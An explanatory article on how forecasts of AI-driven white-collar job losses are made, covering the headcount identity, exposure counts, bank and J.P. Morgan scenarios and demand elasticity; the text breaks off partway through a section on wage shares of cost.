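# Forecasts of white-collar job losses from AI, and when higher productivity reduces headcount

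## Output, productivity and headcount

Knowledge-intensive white-collar work is office work that produces information and relies mainly on trained judgement, such as financial analysis, accounting, legal drafting, underwriting and software development. White-collar work also includes clerical jobs such as data entry and call handling. AI systems that write text and code now speed up many of these tasks. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports output gains of 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, which observe people doing their ordinary work. Much of the debate is about how gains of this size affect the number of people employed.

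Forecasters disagree about whether productivity gains from AI will lead to job losses or growth. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* includes his forecast beside several older ones that failed. In *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, the venture capital firm a16z argues that job-loss forecasts rest on the "lump-of-labour" fallacy, the belief that the world contains a fixed amount of work. Amodei sells AI and a16z invests in it, so both have a financial interest in the technology.

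Employers also disagree. The Conference Board, a business research group, asked 775 leaders about the next two years. Five per cent expected AI to raise headcount, 39 per cent expected a slight cut and 32 per cent expected little or no change, according to Tilo's *Only 5% of leaders expect AI to hike headcount* (2026). The property firm JLL asked more than 2,200 executives about the next three to five years, and 61 per cent expected more staff, according to Tilo's *Most business leaders expect AI to grow workforces, not shrink them* (2026). JLL benefits when offices are full, and its survey covered a longer period, so a firm planning to cut staff in 2027 and expand by 2030 could truthfully give both answers. The answers are more guesses than plans, since only about one company in nine has built AI's effects into its workforce planning throughout the business, according to The Conference Board's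 *Just 11% of Companies Have Fully Integrated AI Implications into Workforce Planning* (2026). Chief executives surveyed by the consultancy EY expected growth with fewer staff, according to the headline of Human Resources Director's *AI will drive growth at lower headcount, CEOs believe* (2026).

People who forecast job losses tend to hold output fixed and estimate how many workers a firm can spare, while people who forecast growth hold the workforce fixed and estimate how much more it will produce. Most real cases fall between the two, with some increase in output and some reduction in headcount.

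### The headcount identity

Headcount is the number of people employed in a job, firm or industry. Labour productivity is output per worker. From those two definitions it follows that

headcount = output ÷ output per worker.

By definition, headcount equals output divided by output per worker. If 100 analysts at a firm write 1,000 reports a month, each writes ten. New software that makes them 25 per cent more productive raises this to 12.5 each. The firm then needs 80 analysts (1,000 ÷ 12.5) if clients still want 1,000 reports a month, and all 100 if they want 1,250.

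Now suppose that clients want 1,100. The firm does 10 per cent more business than before but needs only 88 analysts. Headcount falls whenever output grows more slowly than output per worker, so the common claim that productivity cuts jobs only when demand stays flat is too strong. If output grows by a fraction *q* and output per worker by a fraction *p*, the new headcount is the old one multiplied by (1 + *q*) ÷ (1 + *p*), which here is 1.10 ÷ 1.25, or 0.88.

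A 25 per cent rise in output per worker lets a firm produce the same amount with 20 per cent fewer staff, because 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8. A tool that saves 25 per cent of everyone's time has a larger effect, raising output per worker by a third.

The firm could also cut hours instead of jobs. It could keep all 100 analysts, produce the same 1,000 reports and cut each analyst's month from 160 hours to 128, which amounts to a four-day week. Headcount would stay the same although the firm needed a fifth less labour. Keynes expected productivity gains to shorten working hours in this way and predicted a 15-hour week; a16z treats his mistake as evidence that people find new things to do with freed time. That is fair evidence about the economy as a whole, but it doesn't show whether anyone wants another 250 reports from these analysts.

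The 25 per cent has to be net of the time spent checking and repairing what the machine wrote. *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* (Trattner, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of managers in one large American survey had repaired or redone work for which a colleague had relied on AI. The analysts may also use the time they save to write better reports instead of more of them, in which case the firm still has 1,000 reports and 100 analysts, and neither number reflects the gain. Matt Rosenbaum, a researcher at the Conference Board, warned that time saved "doesn't necessarily translate into fewer employees or lower costs".

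### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is a single piece of work, such as reading a scan. A job is the set of tasks one person does, and an occupation is everyone who does a similar set, whoever employs them. Radiologists read scans, but they also check their findings against the patient's history, judge urgency, communicate the results and sign the report. Chicago Booth Review uses radiologists to show the difference between tasks and jobs, because AI has been used in medical imaging for years and radiologists are in short supply.

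The distinction changes the arithmetic. Suppose that drafting takes 40 per cent of an analyst's month and that software lets the analyst draft 25 per cent more per hour. Drafting time falls by a fifth, which frees 8 per cent of the month, and the analyst's total output rises by about 9 per cent. At constant output the firm would need 92 analysts, not 80. Anyone who carries a result from a task-level experiment straight into a headcount forecast has skipped this step. (The 25 per cent in the example of the 100 analysts is a gain on the whole job.)

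Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite an estimate that around 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the share of jobs with high exposure in high-income countries at 5.5 per cent. Any count of exposed jobs depends on how much exposure qualifies, since a loose threshold includes most office workers and a strict one includes few. Neither figure is a count of jobs lost. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stress that exposure measures capture whether automation is feasible, but not the costs, laws and habits that determine whether and when a firm automates.

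Forecasts can also miss what people do all day. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, compares it with the National Economic Council, which hires similar young economists. Junior staff at the Council of Economic Advisers mostly analyse and write, while those at the National Economic Council run meetings and build coalitions. Furman thinks that juniors at the National Economic Council are mostly safer from AI than some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers, which their qualifications would not suggest. He says this is one insider's judgement, with almost no data behind it (Furman (2026), *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*).

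### Layoffs and unfilled posts

Displacement means that machines now do work that people used to do. A firm can go from 100 analysts to about 80 by laying off 20 of them or by not replacing those who leave. If a tenth of the analysts quit or retire each year and none are replaced, 81 remain after two years without any layoffs. Layoff figures don't include this loss, which falls on applicants who would otherwise have been hired.

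*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) matched an official Danish survey of firms' technology use to monthly wage records and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen about 11 per cent below trend relative to firms without AI. The gap came from reduced hiring, not from departures, and the number of workers with under two years' service fell roughly a quarter below trend. The paper does not claim that AI caused the gap, since firms may have chosen to use AI and to hire less as part of the same strategy.

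American figures look similar. In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, and they describe the missing workers as people firms never hired. They add that higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026).

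AI can also take over tasks without reducing a firm's headcount. IKEA introduced a customer-service bot in 2021, and by the summer of 2026 it was handling nearly three-quarters of the customers who used it. IKEA kept its 8,500 call-centre staff and retrained them over two years to handle hard cases and sell interior design by video. Trattner, who describes the case, notes that the staff who still take calls now deal with whatever the bot got wrong or could not judge.

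### Four places to count

AI can reduce employment at one level and raise it at another, so a claim about its effect on jobs needs to specify whether the count covers an occupation, a firm, an industry or the whole economy.

Suppose the firm with 100 analysts also employs 60 other people, in jobs such as sales and editing. Its only rival has 50 analysts, who write 500 reports a month, and 30 other staff. The first firm adopts the software, cuts its prices and wins 200 reports a month from the rival, which does not adopt it. The first firm now writes 1,200 reports with 96 analysts and hires 20 more people to serve the new clients. The rival writes 300 reports with 30 analysts and lays off 10 of its other staff. The clients of both firms spend less on reports and more on other things, which adds 20 jobs to the 1,000 elsewhere in this small economy.

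| Where jobs are counted | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation (analysts at both firms) | 150 | 126 | −24 |
| Adopting firm | 160 | 176 | +16 |
| Rival firm | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Industry (both firms) | 240 | 226 | −14 |
| Whole economy | 1,240 | 1,246 | +6 |

The adopting firm's payroll grew after it brought in AI. But clients want no more reports than before, so the industry still writes 1,500 a month, and all the growth in the firm's output is work its rival lost. Evidence that AI-using firms are hiring therefore can't show, on its own, that AI raises employment. The 20 new jobs elsewhere are an assumption, and with ten instead, the last line of the table would be −4.

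Real data show similar splits, though not always in the same direction. In Denmark, employment at AI adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff fell about 15 per cent below its earlier path, while larger adopters stayed on their earlier path and moved people out of the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment fell in highly exposed industries, but Bonin and colleagues could attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms' adoption of AI. National employment barely changed, because the adopters that shrank employ too few people to affect the total. In the United States, white-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to Irwin and Brown.

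The level at which a study can detect effects depends on its design. The economists Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workers who used chatbots with workers in the same occupation, at similar firms, who did not. An article in ProMarket points out that such comparisons miss effects on a whole region or sector. For example, if more productive software engineers draw new firms to a city, people in less exposed jobs there also benefit. Within the firm, the model in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates a productivity effect, which is common to the whole firm, from changes in the tasks of each type of worker. A company's demand for staff can therefore rise overall while its demand for one type of worker falls.

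### From productivity to headcount

The identity can be used to calculate headcount only if output is known, and a productivity gain does not determine how much output people will want. Bengio and colleagues write that higher output per worker can raise employment or wages if demand for that output grows at least as much, and that firms may cut jobs or pay if it does not. Economists call the degree to which buyers respond to a lower price the price elasticity of demand. In some places, no price is involved and someone decides how much to produce. Furman estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35-person Council of Economic Advisers did. At constant output, that would make output per person up to 3.5 times as high. But Furman considers the old output less important than what such a council should do from now on, which could be a good deal more than it used to do.

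The identity also assumes that extra output needs extra people. At 12.5 reports per analyst, every additional 125 reports a month requires ten more analysts. But if the software writes the whole report and nobody has to check it, another thousand reports create no work for analysts. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) distinguish technologies that take over nearly all of an occupation, as automatic switching did to telephone operators, from tools that handle a narrow set of tasks. The broad technologies sharply reduce demand for the workers, while narrow tools free workers' time for other tasks, so demand for those workers may hold up or even rise.

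Headcount can also fall temporarily while demand catches up with productivity. Suppose the analysts' software arrives all at once and demand for reports grows by 7.7 per cent a year. The firm needs 80 analysts at the start, 86 after a year, 93 after two and 100 after three. Comparing headcount just before the software arrived with headcount three years later would show no effect. Most economic models of automation, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, make this kind of before-and-after comparison and ignore the period between, when displaced workers may be unemployed or lack the skills for available jobs. If a second 25 per cent gain arrives before the three years are up, each analyst writes 15.6 reports a month and the firm again needs only 80 analysts at the end of the third year. Jobs can be lost even when the economy is growing fast. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios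 for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the economy grows by 15 per cent a year by 2030 while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

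## How white-collar job-loss forecasts are made

Forecasting headcount requires estimates of both total output and output per worker, but few published forecasts of AI job losses include both. Forecasters usually start from something easier to measure, such as the tasks software could do, the money firms might spend on it, or executives' opinions, and leave their assumptions about demand unstated. The best-known figures (47 per cent of jobs, half of entry-level jobs, 24 million jobs) therefore estimate different things.

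### Counts of exposed jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning specialists first judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using nine measures of how much an occupation relied on things that machines did badly, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. They classed an occupation as high-risk if the model gave it a probability of automation above 70 per cent. They did not model demand, and wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would be lost.

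Their method also treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the analysis in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) with survey data on what individual workers do, and the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9 per cent across 21 countries. Both studies considered the same technology, and most of the difference came from using data on individual workers instead of job titles.

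*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, gives the equivalent figures for language models. It estimates that about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent could have at least half affected. A task counts as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half, as Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

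That definition allows a rough estimate of the labour saved. If all tasks take equal time and firms use the software wherever it helps, a worker with half their tasks exposed saves at least a quarter of their time, and one with a tenth exposed saves at least a twentieth. If 19 per cent of workers save a quarter and another 61 per cent save a twentieth, the total is about 8 per cent of all working time. This is a lower bound, because both thresholds are minimums, but it is a tenth of the headline number. Jobs would fall by 8 per cent only if demand for output did not grow.

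Readers often treat estimates of how many jobs AI could affect as forecasts of job losses. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Why AI might strain the economy before it booms* says AI could affect 80 per cent of Americans "in some way", in the same sentence as displacement estimates of 14 to 30 per cent. Imas describes a dashboard that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made as a weekend project, using a language model to score how digital each occupation was. The scores spread on social media as a ranking of jobs AI would eliminate, although the project's website included a warning against reading them that way.

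Some forecasters add up fractions of jobs. The Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani (2023) estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. In such a count, ten people who each have a tenth of their work exposed add up to one job. A firm that employs all ten might manage with nine, but ten firms that employ one each would still need all ten.

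To forecast displacement from exposure, a forecaster has to assume how many exposed jobs will disappear. An older J.P. Morgan analysis on the website of Chase, its retail bank, took the International Monetary Fund's count of vulnerable American jobs and assumed that machines would replace half of them in 20 years. It concluded that productivity would rise by about 17.5 per cent, adding $7 trillion to official projections of GDP. Productivity rises by about that much when 85 people do the work of 100 (1 ÷ 0.85 is 1.18), so the bank seems to have assumed that about 15 per cent of jobs would go. But GDP rises by the full amount only if the other 15 people find equally productive work, so the scenario implies large displacement but no lasting fall in employment.

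### What executives expect

In May 2025, Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He repeated the warning about jobs, with the same range of years, in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The forecast is his judgement about how fast AI will improve and how quickly firms will use it, and he gave no calculation for it. Retellings have changed the forecast. For example, J.P. Morgan Private Bank writes that the jobs will be "disrupted", which could also mean that people keep their jobs but do different work.

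Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would not by itself raise American unemployment to the forecast 20 per cent. In a workforce of about 163 million, a rise from, say, 5 to 20 per cent would put more than 24 million additional people out of work. That is about a third of the 71 million American knowledge workers counted in J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Jobs in the AI revolution*, and half of the entry-level jobs would be far fewer. For unemployment to reach 20 per cent, many experienced staff would have to lose their jobs too, or people who had lost their jobs would have to cut their spending enough to cause further job losses. The lower forecast of 10 per cent is easier to reach because it needs only about 8 million more people out of work. Half of the entry-level jobs could account for that number if nearly a quarter of knowledge jobs were entry-level and nobody who lost one found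 other work.

Amodei also gave no figure for demand. If firms want the same amount of entry-level work as before, halving the number of juniors requires each remaining junior to produce twice as much. If firms want 20 per cent more, each has to produce 2.4 times as much. Field experiments have found gains of 15 to 30 per cent. Firms could also stop hiring juniors and have senior staff do the juniors' work with AI, in which case experiments on juniors' productivity are little help in predicting how many juniors a firm will want.

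Surveys of ordinary firms produce much milder forecasts. S&P Global asked companies around the world how AI investment would change their employment over the following 12 months, and the net balance was −2 points. This means that the share of firms expecting a decrease was 2 points larger than the share expecting an increase, not that employment will fall by 2 per cent. The one-year horizon also leaves out most of what Amodei was forecasting.

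J.P. Morgan Private Bank also asked an AI language model for a forecast. The model answered that AI would displace 3 to 6 per cent of the American workforce (roughly 5 to 10 million people) within three years, and another 10 to 15 per cent over the next decade. Because language models learn from published text, this answer is probably a blend of existing forecasts and adds no evidence to them.

### Estimates for banks

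Banks attract their own forecasts because so much of their work is handling documents and data. In January 2025 Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, estimated that banks worldwide would cut up to 200,000 jobs over three to five years. It had surveyed 93 chief information and technology officers, who on average expected a net cut of 3 per cent of staff. At the end of 2025 Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that 35 European banks alone would cut more than 200,000 jobs by 2030, about a tenth of their staff. The totals are similar, but the second forecast is far more severe because it covers far fewer banks.

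By June 2026 Morgan Stanley had doubled its forecast of job losses, to as much as 20 per cent of the sector, according to Norman's (2026) column *From mild to wild* in the London newspaper City AM. Norman wrote the column after Standard Chartered announced thousands of job cuts. He also described another bank's chief insisting over lunch that AI was having no material effect on jobs.

A 25 per cent rise in output per worker would lead to a 20 per cent cut in jobs if banks did no more business than before, and any growth in business would make the cut smaller. The Bloomberg figure loosely allows for growth, because it averages the overall change technology chiefs expect, including the effect of any new business. But technology chiefs do not usually decide how many people a bank employs, and they have often had to justify the cost of the software to the people who do.

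In early 2026, another team at Morgan Stanley argued that most people displaced by AI will find new jobs, many of which do not exist yet, in a research report described by Fortune (2026). The team pointed to electrification, the tractor, the computer and the internet, none of which replaced labour overall. This is consistent with the forecast of bank job losses, because a fifth of bank jobs can go while total employment grows. The historical argument does not cover how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs or what those jobs will pay.

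In an August 2025 note reported by Fortune (2025), JPMorgan economist Murat Tasci warned that the next recession could bring large-scale displacement in occupations made up mainly of non-routine mental work. Firms have tended to automate during downturns, but white-collar workers have so far avoided the worst effects. A recession would lower demand while firms adopted AI tools, so lower output and higher productivity would both reduce headcount. Nobody can test this forecast until there is a recession.

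### J.P. Morgan's 24 million jobs

In November 2026, newspapers reported that J.P. Morgan expected AI to displace 24 million knowledge workers in five years. The figure comes from a J.P. Morgan Wealth Management scenario that starts from the cost of data centres. The bank's summaries of its 2027 outlook cover the spending side of the calculation, and press accounts cover the jobs side.

J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Inflation, a fragmented world and the next phase of AI* (2026) estimates that customers would have to spend about $2.9 trillion a year on AI in the early 2030s to cover the costs of the data centres projected for the end of 2029. It puts potential spending by businesses, consumers and governments at about $3.6 trillion. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Three forces. One global competition for capital* gives a similar total of $3.5 trillion, or about 9 per cent of the wages of the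 world's knowledge workers. Its estimates are illustrative and "not a forecast", according to a footnote.

The jobs calculation then has four steps.

1. Businesses spend about $2.4 trillion a year on AI by the early 2030s, a figure that appears in *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* (2026), from the news site bdnews24.com.
2. Half of that, $1.2 trillion, replaces labour. The other half makes existing workers more productive.
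3. AI does the replaced work at about half the cost of the people who would have done it, as Open Magazine's *AI Could Put 24 Million Jobs at Risk in Five Years* explains. So $1.2 trillion of AI replaces work that would have cost $2.4 trillion in staff.
4. The result is 24 million jobs over five years, or 1.3 per cent of the world's knowledge workers a year.

Dividing $2.4 trillion by 24 million gives an implied yearly cost of $100,000 per replaced worker. The AI that replaces each one costs $50,000. The bank's other figures give a similar cost per worker. If 4.8 million jobs a year are 1.3 per cent of knowledge workers, there are about 370 million knowledge workers. If $3.5 trillion is 9 per cent of their wages, they earn about $39 trillion in total, or roughly $105,000 each.

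The scenario's average of $100,000 per displaced job is high for knowledge workers worldwide. Even in the United States, where pay is high, J.P. Morgan Private Bank gives their average salary as $85,000. The scenario makes more sense if most of the jobs are American and the total includes benefits and payroll taxes. The bank's estimate for the United States assumes that two-thirds of the displaced jobs, 16 million, are American. If the full cost of an American worker is $120,000, those jobs cost $1.92 trillion, and the other 8 million cost $60,000 each. If the total covered only salaries, the 8 million jobs outside the United States would have to pay an average of $130,000, which is not believable.

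The American share is a strong assumption. The 16 million American job losses would be more than a fifth of the country's 71 million knowledge workers, while the 8 million elsewhere would be under 3 per cent of about 300 million. The American forecast therefore depends on firms there replacing people at about eight times the rate of firms in other countries. American firms may well adopt AI faster, and they have more to save per worker.

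Written as a formula, the scenario is

jobs displaced = (AI spending × share replacing labour) ÷ (AI's cost relative to a worker's × cost of a worker).

The result is proportional to each term, and the bank chose round numbers for the two that matter most, the replaced share and the relative cost.

| Change to the scenario | Jobs displaced over five years |
|---|---|
| None | 24 million |
| A quarter of AI spending replaces labour | 12 million |
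| Three-quarters of AI spending replaces labour | 36 million |
| AI costs a quarter as much as the worker | 48 million |
| AI costs three-quarters as much as the worker | 16 million |
| A worker costs $60,000, not $100,000 | 40 million |
| Businesses spend $1.2 trillion a year on AI | 12 million |

The relative-cost rows hold spending fixed, which is artificial. If AI became much cheaper, firms could replace the same people and spend less.

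The bank's figure of 24 million displaced jobs does not show whether knowledge-worker employment would rise or fall, because that also depends on demand. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Could Displace 24 Million Knowledge-Worker Jobs Worldwide In 5 Years*, the 24 million are jobs that firms would otherwise have filled, so the comparison is with a future without AI, not with today. If the knowledge workforce would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year, it would have gone from 370 million to about 409 million in five years. Displacing 24 million would leave 385 million, which is 15 million more than now, although newspapers reported the scenario as a loss of 24 million jobs. With no underlying growth, the workforce would fall to 346 million.

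Second, the scenario counts no job losses from the $1.2 trillion that makes people more productive. That is right only if demand for their output grows as fast as their productivity. If those tools made the remaining 346 million workers 5 per cent more productive and they produced no more than before, another 16 million jobs would be lost. The bank has in effect assumed that demand stays flat for work that AI replaces but grows as fast as productivity for work that AI assists.

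Third, firms would save $1.2 trillion a year by replacing staff who cost $2.4 trillion with AI that costs half as much. That money would go to customers through lower prices or to shareholders through higher profits, and they would spend at least some of it. If they spent all of it on goods and services that need one worker for every $200,000 of sales, it would support 6 million jobs, a quarter of the number displaced. Most of those jobs would probably be in other occupations.

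The job losses also matter to the investment case. Without the $1.2 trillion spent on replacing labour, potential spending falls from $3.6 trillion to $2.4 trillion, half a trillion less than the data centres need. Businesses might spend the $1.2 trillion on productivity tools instead, which would close the gap. If they would not, the data centres' owners need AI to replace about 10 million workers to break even. J.P. Morgan, which advises clients on whether to invest in AI, was asking what would have to happen for the spending to pay off, not predicting what employers will do.

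J.P. Morgan thinks AI is more likely to change the tasks within jobs than to eliminate whole jobs, and that much of any displacement would come through unfilled posts, according to Open Magazine and Free Press Journal. Both also report the bank's estimate that AI assists only 6 per cent of American work hours, although two-thirds of tasks may be exposed. But the bank also has a scenario in which the United States loses 16 million jobs over five years, or about 2 per cent of payrolls a year. By the bank's comparisons, that is more than four times the pace of manufacturing losses in the 2000s and close to the rate of the Great Recession, but it lasts five years instead of two. An earlier scenario from J.P. Morgan Private Bank had 10 million jobs lost over ten years, which its analysts thought would far outpace past technological change. The new scenario has the United States alone losing jobs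 at three times that rate.

Citrini Research, an investment newsletter, published a 2026 scenario that also starts with firms replacing staff with AI, but it includes the drop in consumer spending that results from the lost wages.

### Economists who disagree

The Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists to forecast the effects of AI on the economy. Five expected a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected net growth, according to Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. All 15 who answered thought AI would raise productivity, but they disagreed about how that would affect jobs. Chandar, Justin Wolfers, Pascual Restrepo, Rebecca Henderson and Daron Acemoglu expected a loss. They also thought AI was more likely to replace workers than to complement them, and that it would reduce demand for white-collar work.

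Chandar thinks the economists were partly answering different questions. "Net job loss" could mean that a smaller share of people work, that people work fewer hours, or that wages fall. He took it to mean a fall in the share of people of prime working age who have a job or are looking for one. The survey question also didn't specify a time horizon, and he thought mainly about the next 50 years. Over that period he expects AI to do most physical tasks as well as most office ones. An economist thinking about the next five years could agree with him on everything and still answer "no change". Chandar suspects that those who chose "no change" meant a very small or very uncertain change.

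Labour supply, meaning people's willingness to work, accounts for more of the difference. Most discussion of AI and jobs is about labour demand, or how many workers firms want. But if households need wages to live on, people who lose one job will look for another and accept lower pay or fewer hours if they have to. Falling demand for labour then reduces wages and hours, while the number of people in work barely changes. Chandar notes that the share of American adults of prime working age in the labour force has been roughly flat for 25 years. Hours have changed far more. People in Western countries worked around 40 per cent more in the mid-19th century than they do now. An economist who expects this pattern to continue can forecast no net job loss and still expect a very bad decade for office workers.

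Higher wages affect how much people work in two ways. They make an extra hour of work more rewarding, which economists call the substitution effect, and they make people rich enough to want more free time, which is the income effect. Income from owning shares or land has only the income effect, because it doesn't depend on working. Chandar expects AI to make the economy much richer and raise the returns on capital, and people to receive some of that income directly or through governments. He therefore predicts that fewer people will work in the long run, mostly because they won't need to. For example, someone who received a million dollars a year from the government might well stop working, and would be better off.

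Chandar's forecast of net job loss is close to the opposite of Amodei's, who is worried about people who want work and can't find it. Chandar does not rule that out for the next few years. He describes a possible "messy middle" in which workers adjust slowly, and cites Danny Yagan's research showing that the Great Recession did lasting damage to the people and regions it hit hardest. His forecast also holds everything else constant, including politics and wars, and he would hesitate to bet much money on it. The vote of 5 to 8 to 2 is useful for understanding how economists model the long run, but it is of very little use for predicting how many accountants there will be in 2030.

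### Official projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment by occupation ten years ahead, taking demand into account. Its economists project the size of the labour force and of the economy, then how much each industry will sell, then its output per worker. They divide projected sales by output per worker to get the industry's employment, then split that total among occupations, adjusting the shares where they expect technology to change them.

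Christine Machovec, Michael Rieley and Emily Rolen explained how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics accounts for AI in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025). For 2023 to 2033, the Bureau projected that employment would fall by 4.4 per cent for claims adjusters and 3.9 per cent for credit analysts, because AI could do much of their work and demand would not grow enough to offset this. It projected 17.9 per cent growth for software developers, who are at least as exposed to AI, because it expected firms to want much more software. Its projections for 2024 to 2034, published in August 2025, show total employment growing by 5.2 million, or 3.1 per cent. In J.P. Morgan's scenario, 16 million jobs are displaced in half that time.

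The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the economy will be at full employment in the final year of its projections, so they can show jobs shifting between occupations but not mass unemployment. It also assumes that firms will adopt new technology about as gradually as they have in the past. If firms adopt AI much faster, its employment projections for exposed occupations will be too high.

### Forecasts whose dates have passed

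Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast covered the next "decade or two". By 2023, the end of the first decade, American payrolls had grown from about 136 million to 156 million. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 per cent probability of automation, but the number of people in those jobs rose from about 1.3 million in 2012 to more than 1.5 million in 2022. That growth was closer to 20 per cent than the 13 per cent the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected. The second decade ends in 2033, so the forecast could still come true over the longer period.

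In *Digital Disruption* (2016), Citigroup analysts estimated that banks in the United States and Europe could cut about 30 per cent of their staff between 2015 and 2025, mainly by automating retail banking. They expected a steady decline in staff to speed up, but in the United States it stopped. Banks insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation employed about two million people both at the start of that period and near its end.

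Some forecasts can't be checked because no statistical office records why a job disappeared. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2020*, based on a survey of large employers, forecast that automation could displace 85 million jobs by 2025 and that 97 million new ones could appear. Nobody can say whether either number was right. The Forum's 2025 edition forecasts that 92 million jobs will disappear and 170 million will appear by 2030.

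Amodei's range runs from May 2026, one year after the interview, to May 2030. The early end was wrong. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Is AI taking jobs?* (August 2026) found no sign of mass unemployment from AI in broad labour-market data, though it did find slower hiring, especially in desk jobs with routine tasks. Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast is for 2028 to 2030, and both of Morgan Stanley's cover the same few years.

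The failure of the older forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are two possible reasons for it. Machines may not have been able to do the work in 2023, in which case better machines could still prove Frey and Osborne right. Or machines may have done a good part of the work while demand grew, as when accountants adopted software and clients bought more of what they produce. The record is evidence of what happens to jobs when the software works only in the second case.

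## How much demand must grow to keep headcount steady

People who expect AI to create office jobs usually argue that higher productivity makes work cheaper, which attracts more customers. Suppose that the earlier firm with 100 analysts spends $8,000 a month on each analyst and has no other costs, and that competition keeps the price of a report equal to its cost.

1. Software raises each analyst's output from 10 reports a month to 12.5.
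2. The cost of a report falls from $800 to $640.
3. The firm cuts its price by the same amount, which is 20 per cent.
4. Clients buy more reports because reports are cheaper.
5. The firm employs one analyst for every 12.5 reports that clients buy.

The outcome depends on step 4. If clients bought 10 per cent more reports, only 88 analysts would stay in work. Keeping all 100 takes 1,250 reports a month. Clients would pay $800,000 a month for those (1,250 × $640), the same as they paid for 1,000 reports at the old price. When wages are the only cost, headcount rises and falls with clients' total spending, so it holds steady if that spending doesn't change.

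### The break-even elasticity

Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) derives the general condition. In its model, each worker produces *A* units of output and earns a wage *w*, and customers buy *D*(*p*) units at price *p*. Competition sets the price at *w* ÷ *A*, and the industry needs *D*(*p*) ÷ *A* workers.

Now let *A* rise by 1 per cent. The price falls by 1 per cent, and customers buy *ε* per cent more, where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand. Each unit also takes 1 per cent less labour. The two effects add up to

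percentage change in headcount = *ε* − 1.

Headcount rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, so the break-even elasticity is 1.

The percentages compound for larger productivity gains, so a 20 per cent price cut at an elasticity of 1 raises sales by 25 per cent, not 20. If the elasticity *ε* is the same at every price, a 25 per cent productivity gain multiplies headcount by 1.25 to the power (*ε* − 1).

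| Price elasticity | Reports a month | Clients' monthly spending | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $640,000 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1,118 | $716,000 | 89 |
| 1 | 1,250 | $800,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,563 | $1,000,000 | 125 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the lower price leads clients to buy 118 more reports a month, but the firm still employs 11 fewer analysts.

The same condition applies to tools that only help people work. *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of fertiliser, which raises a farm's output without taking over any of the farmers' tasks. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Tadepalli concludes that nobody can tell that an AI tool is good for workers by inspecting it, because the effect depends on how customers respond.

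The larger the productivity gain, the larger the change in headcount, whether up or down. Bengio and colleagues report gains of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies of single tasks. If a whole job sped up by 60 per cent, the firm would keep 79 of its 100 analysts at an elasticity of 0.5 and employ 160 at an elasticity of 2. Imas uses a more extreme case, a calculator factory whose ten workers become ten times as productive. If demand does not respond, nine lose their jobs. At an elasticity of 0.5 about three would stay, and at 2 the factory would need a hundred. Bessen concludes that faster technical change creates jobs faster when demand is elastic, a point many forecasters miss.

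His result assumes that customers get the whole saving, that wages are the only cost and do not change, and that people still do part of the work. Bessen checked the pricing assumption against the history of cotton and steel. It fits those industries well enough to reproduce a century of rising and then falling employment, but most office work less well.

### When wages are only part of the cost

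A firm that sells reports also pays for data, offices and other staff. Suppose a report costs $2,000, of which $800, or 40 per cent, is analysts' pay. The 25 per cent productivity gain cuts the $800 to $640 but doesn't change the other $1,200. The price falls to $1,840, a cut of 8 per cent instead of 20.

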